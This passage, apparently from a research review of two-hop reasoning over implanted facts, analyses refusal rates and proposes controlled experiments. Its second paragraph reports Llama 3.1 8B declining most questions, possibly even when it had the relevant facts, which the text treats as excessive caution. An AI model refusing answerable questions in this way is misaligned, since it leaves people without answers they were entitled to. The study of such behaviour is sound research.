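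A model can score poorly on questions about new events because it often declines to answer, even if it can reason about them. In ParallelEvents, Zheng and colleagues tested several methods that search a collection of facts and pass the results to Llama 3.1 8B. On average, Llama answered about 17.1% of the questions correctly and 10.4% wrongly, and declined the other 72.5%. It was right on 62% of the questions it attempted, though these may have been the easier ones.

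The paper says in one place that Llama refused to answer even when it had the relevant facts, and in another that the methods often failed to find them. The first would be excessive caution and the second missing knowledge, and neither is faulty inference. Caution is plausible because developers train models not to make claims about events they can't know about. Slocum and colleagues saw the same behaviour with events after the model's training, where the original model's refusal rate was often about half. Moving the invented events to an unspecified past would show how much of the failure comes from the dates.

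### Stronger comparisons

The most useful control would be to teach a model real and invented facts in the same way. An experimenter could find obscure real facts the model doesn't know, match each with an invented one, and train on both with the same number and kind of documents. If the model can't combine facts of either kind, the failure comes from how it learned them, not from some of them being invented. Slocum and colleagues implanted true facts alongside false ones for a similar reason, and Gu and colleagues matched real and invented names for facts in the prompt.

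Pairing an invented fact with a real one can locate the difficulty more precisely. In the pairs that succeeded for Balesni and colleagues, the first fact was invented and the second was real. To test the reverse order, researchers could teach a model that Mira Quist founded a lantern festival in Ulm, then ask who founded the festival in the city where Einstein was born. If familiarity with the bridge entity is enough, the model should often succeed, because Ulm is well known. If the model needs practice using that particular fact as the second step, as the experiments on small networks suggest, it should fail.

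The experimenter should also vary the training text, from a few dozen paraphrases to thousands of different documents per fact, while still testing each fact on its own. Each document should contain only one fact of a pair. If the two-hop score rises with variety, that would mean the earlier scores of zero came from training on too few and too similar documents.

Finally, the experimenter should test several sizes of model from one family, and at least one of the strongest current models, on the same facts and questions. Each model needs three scores: one for single facts, one for two-hop questions answered with written steps, and one for two-hop questions answered immediately. If only the immediate two-hop score improves with size, the small models had the facts but could not combine them without writing out the steps, and their failure does not show that large models have the same limit.
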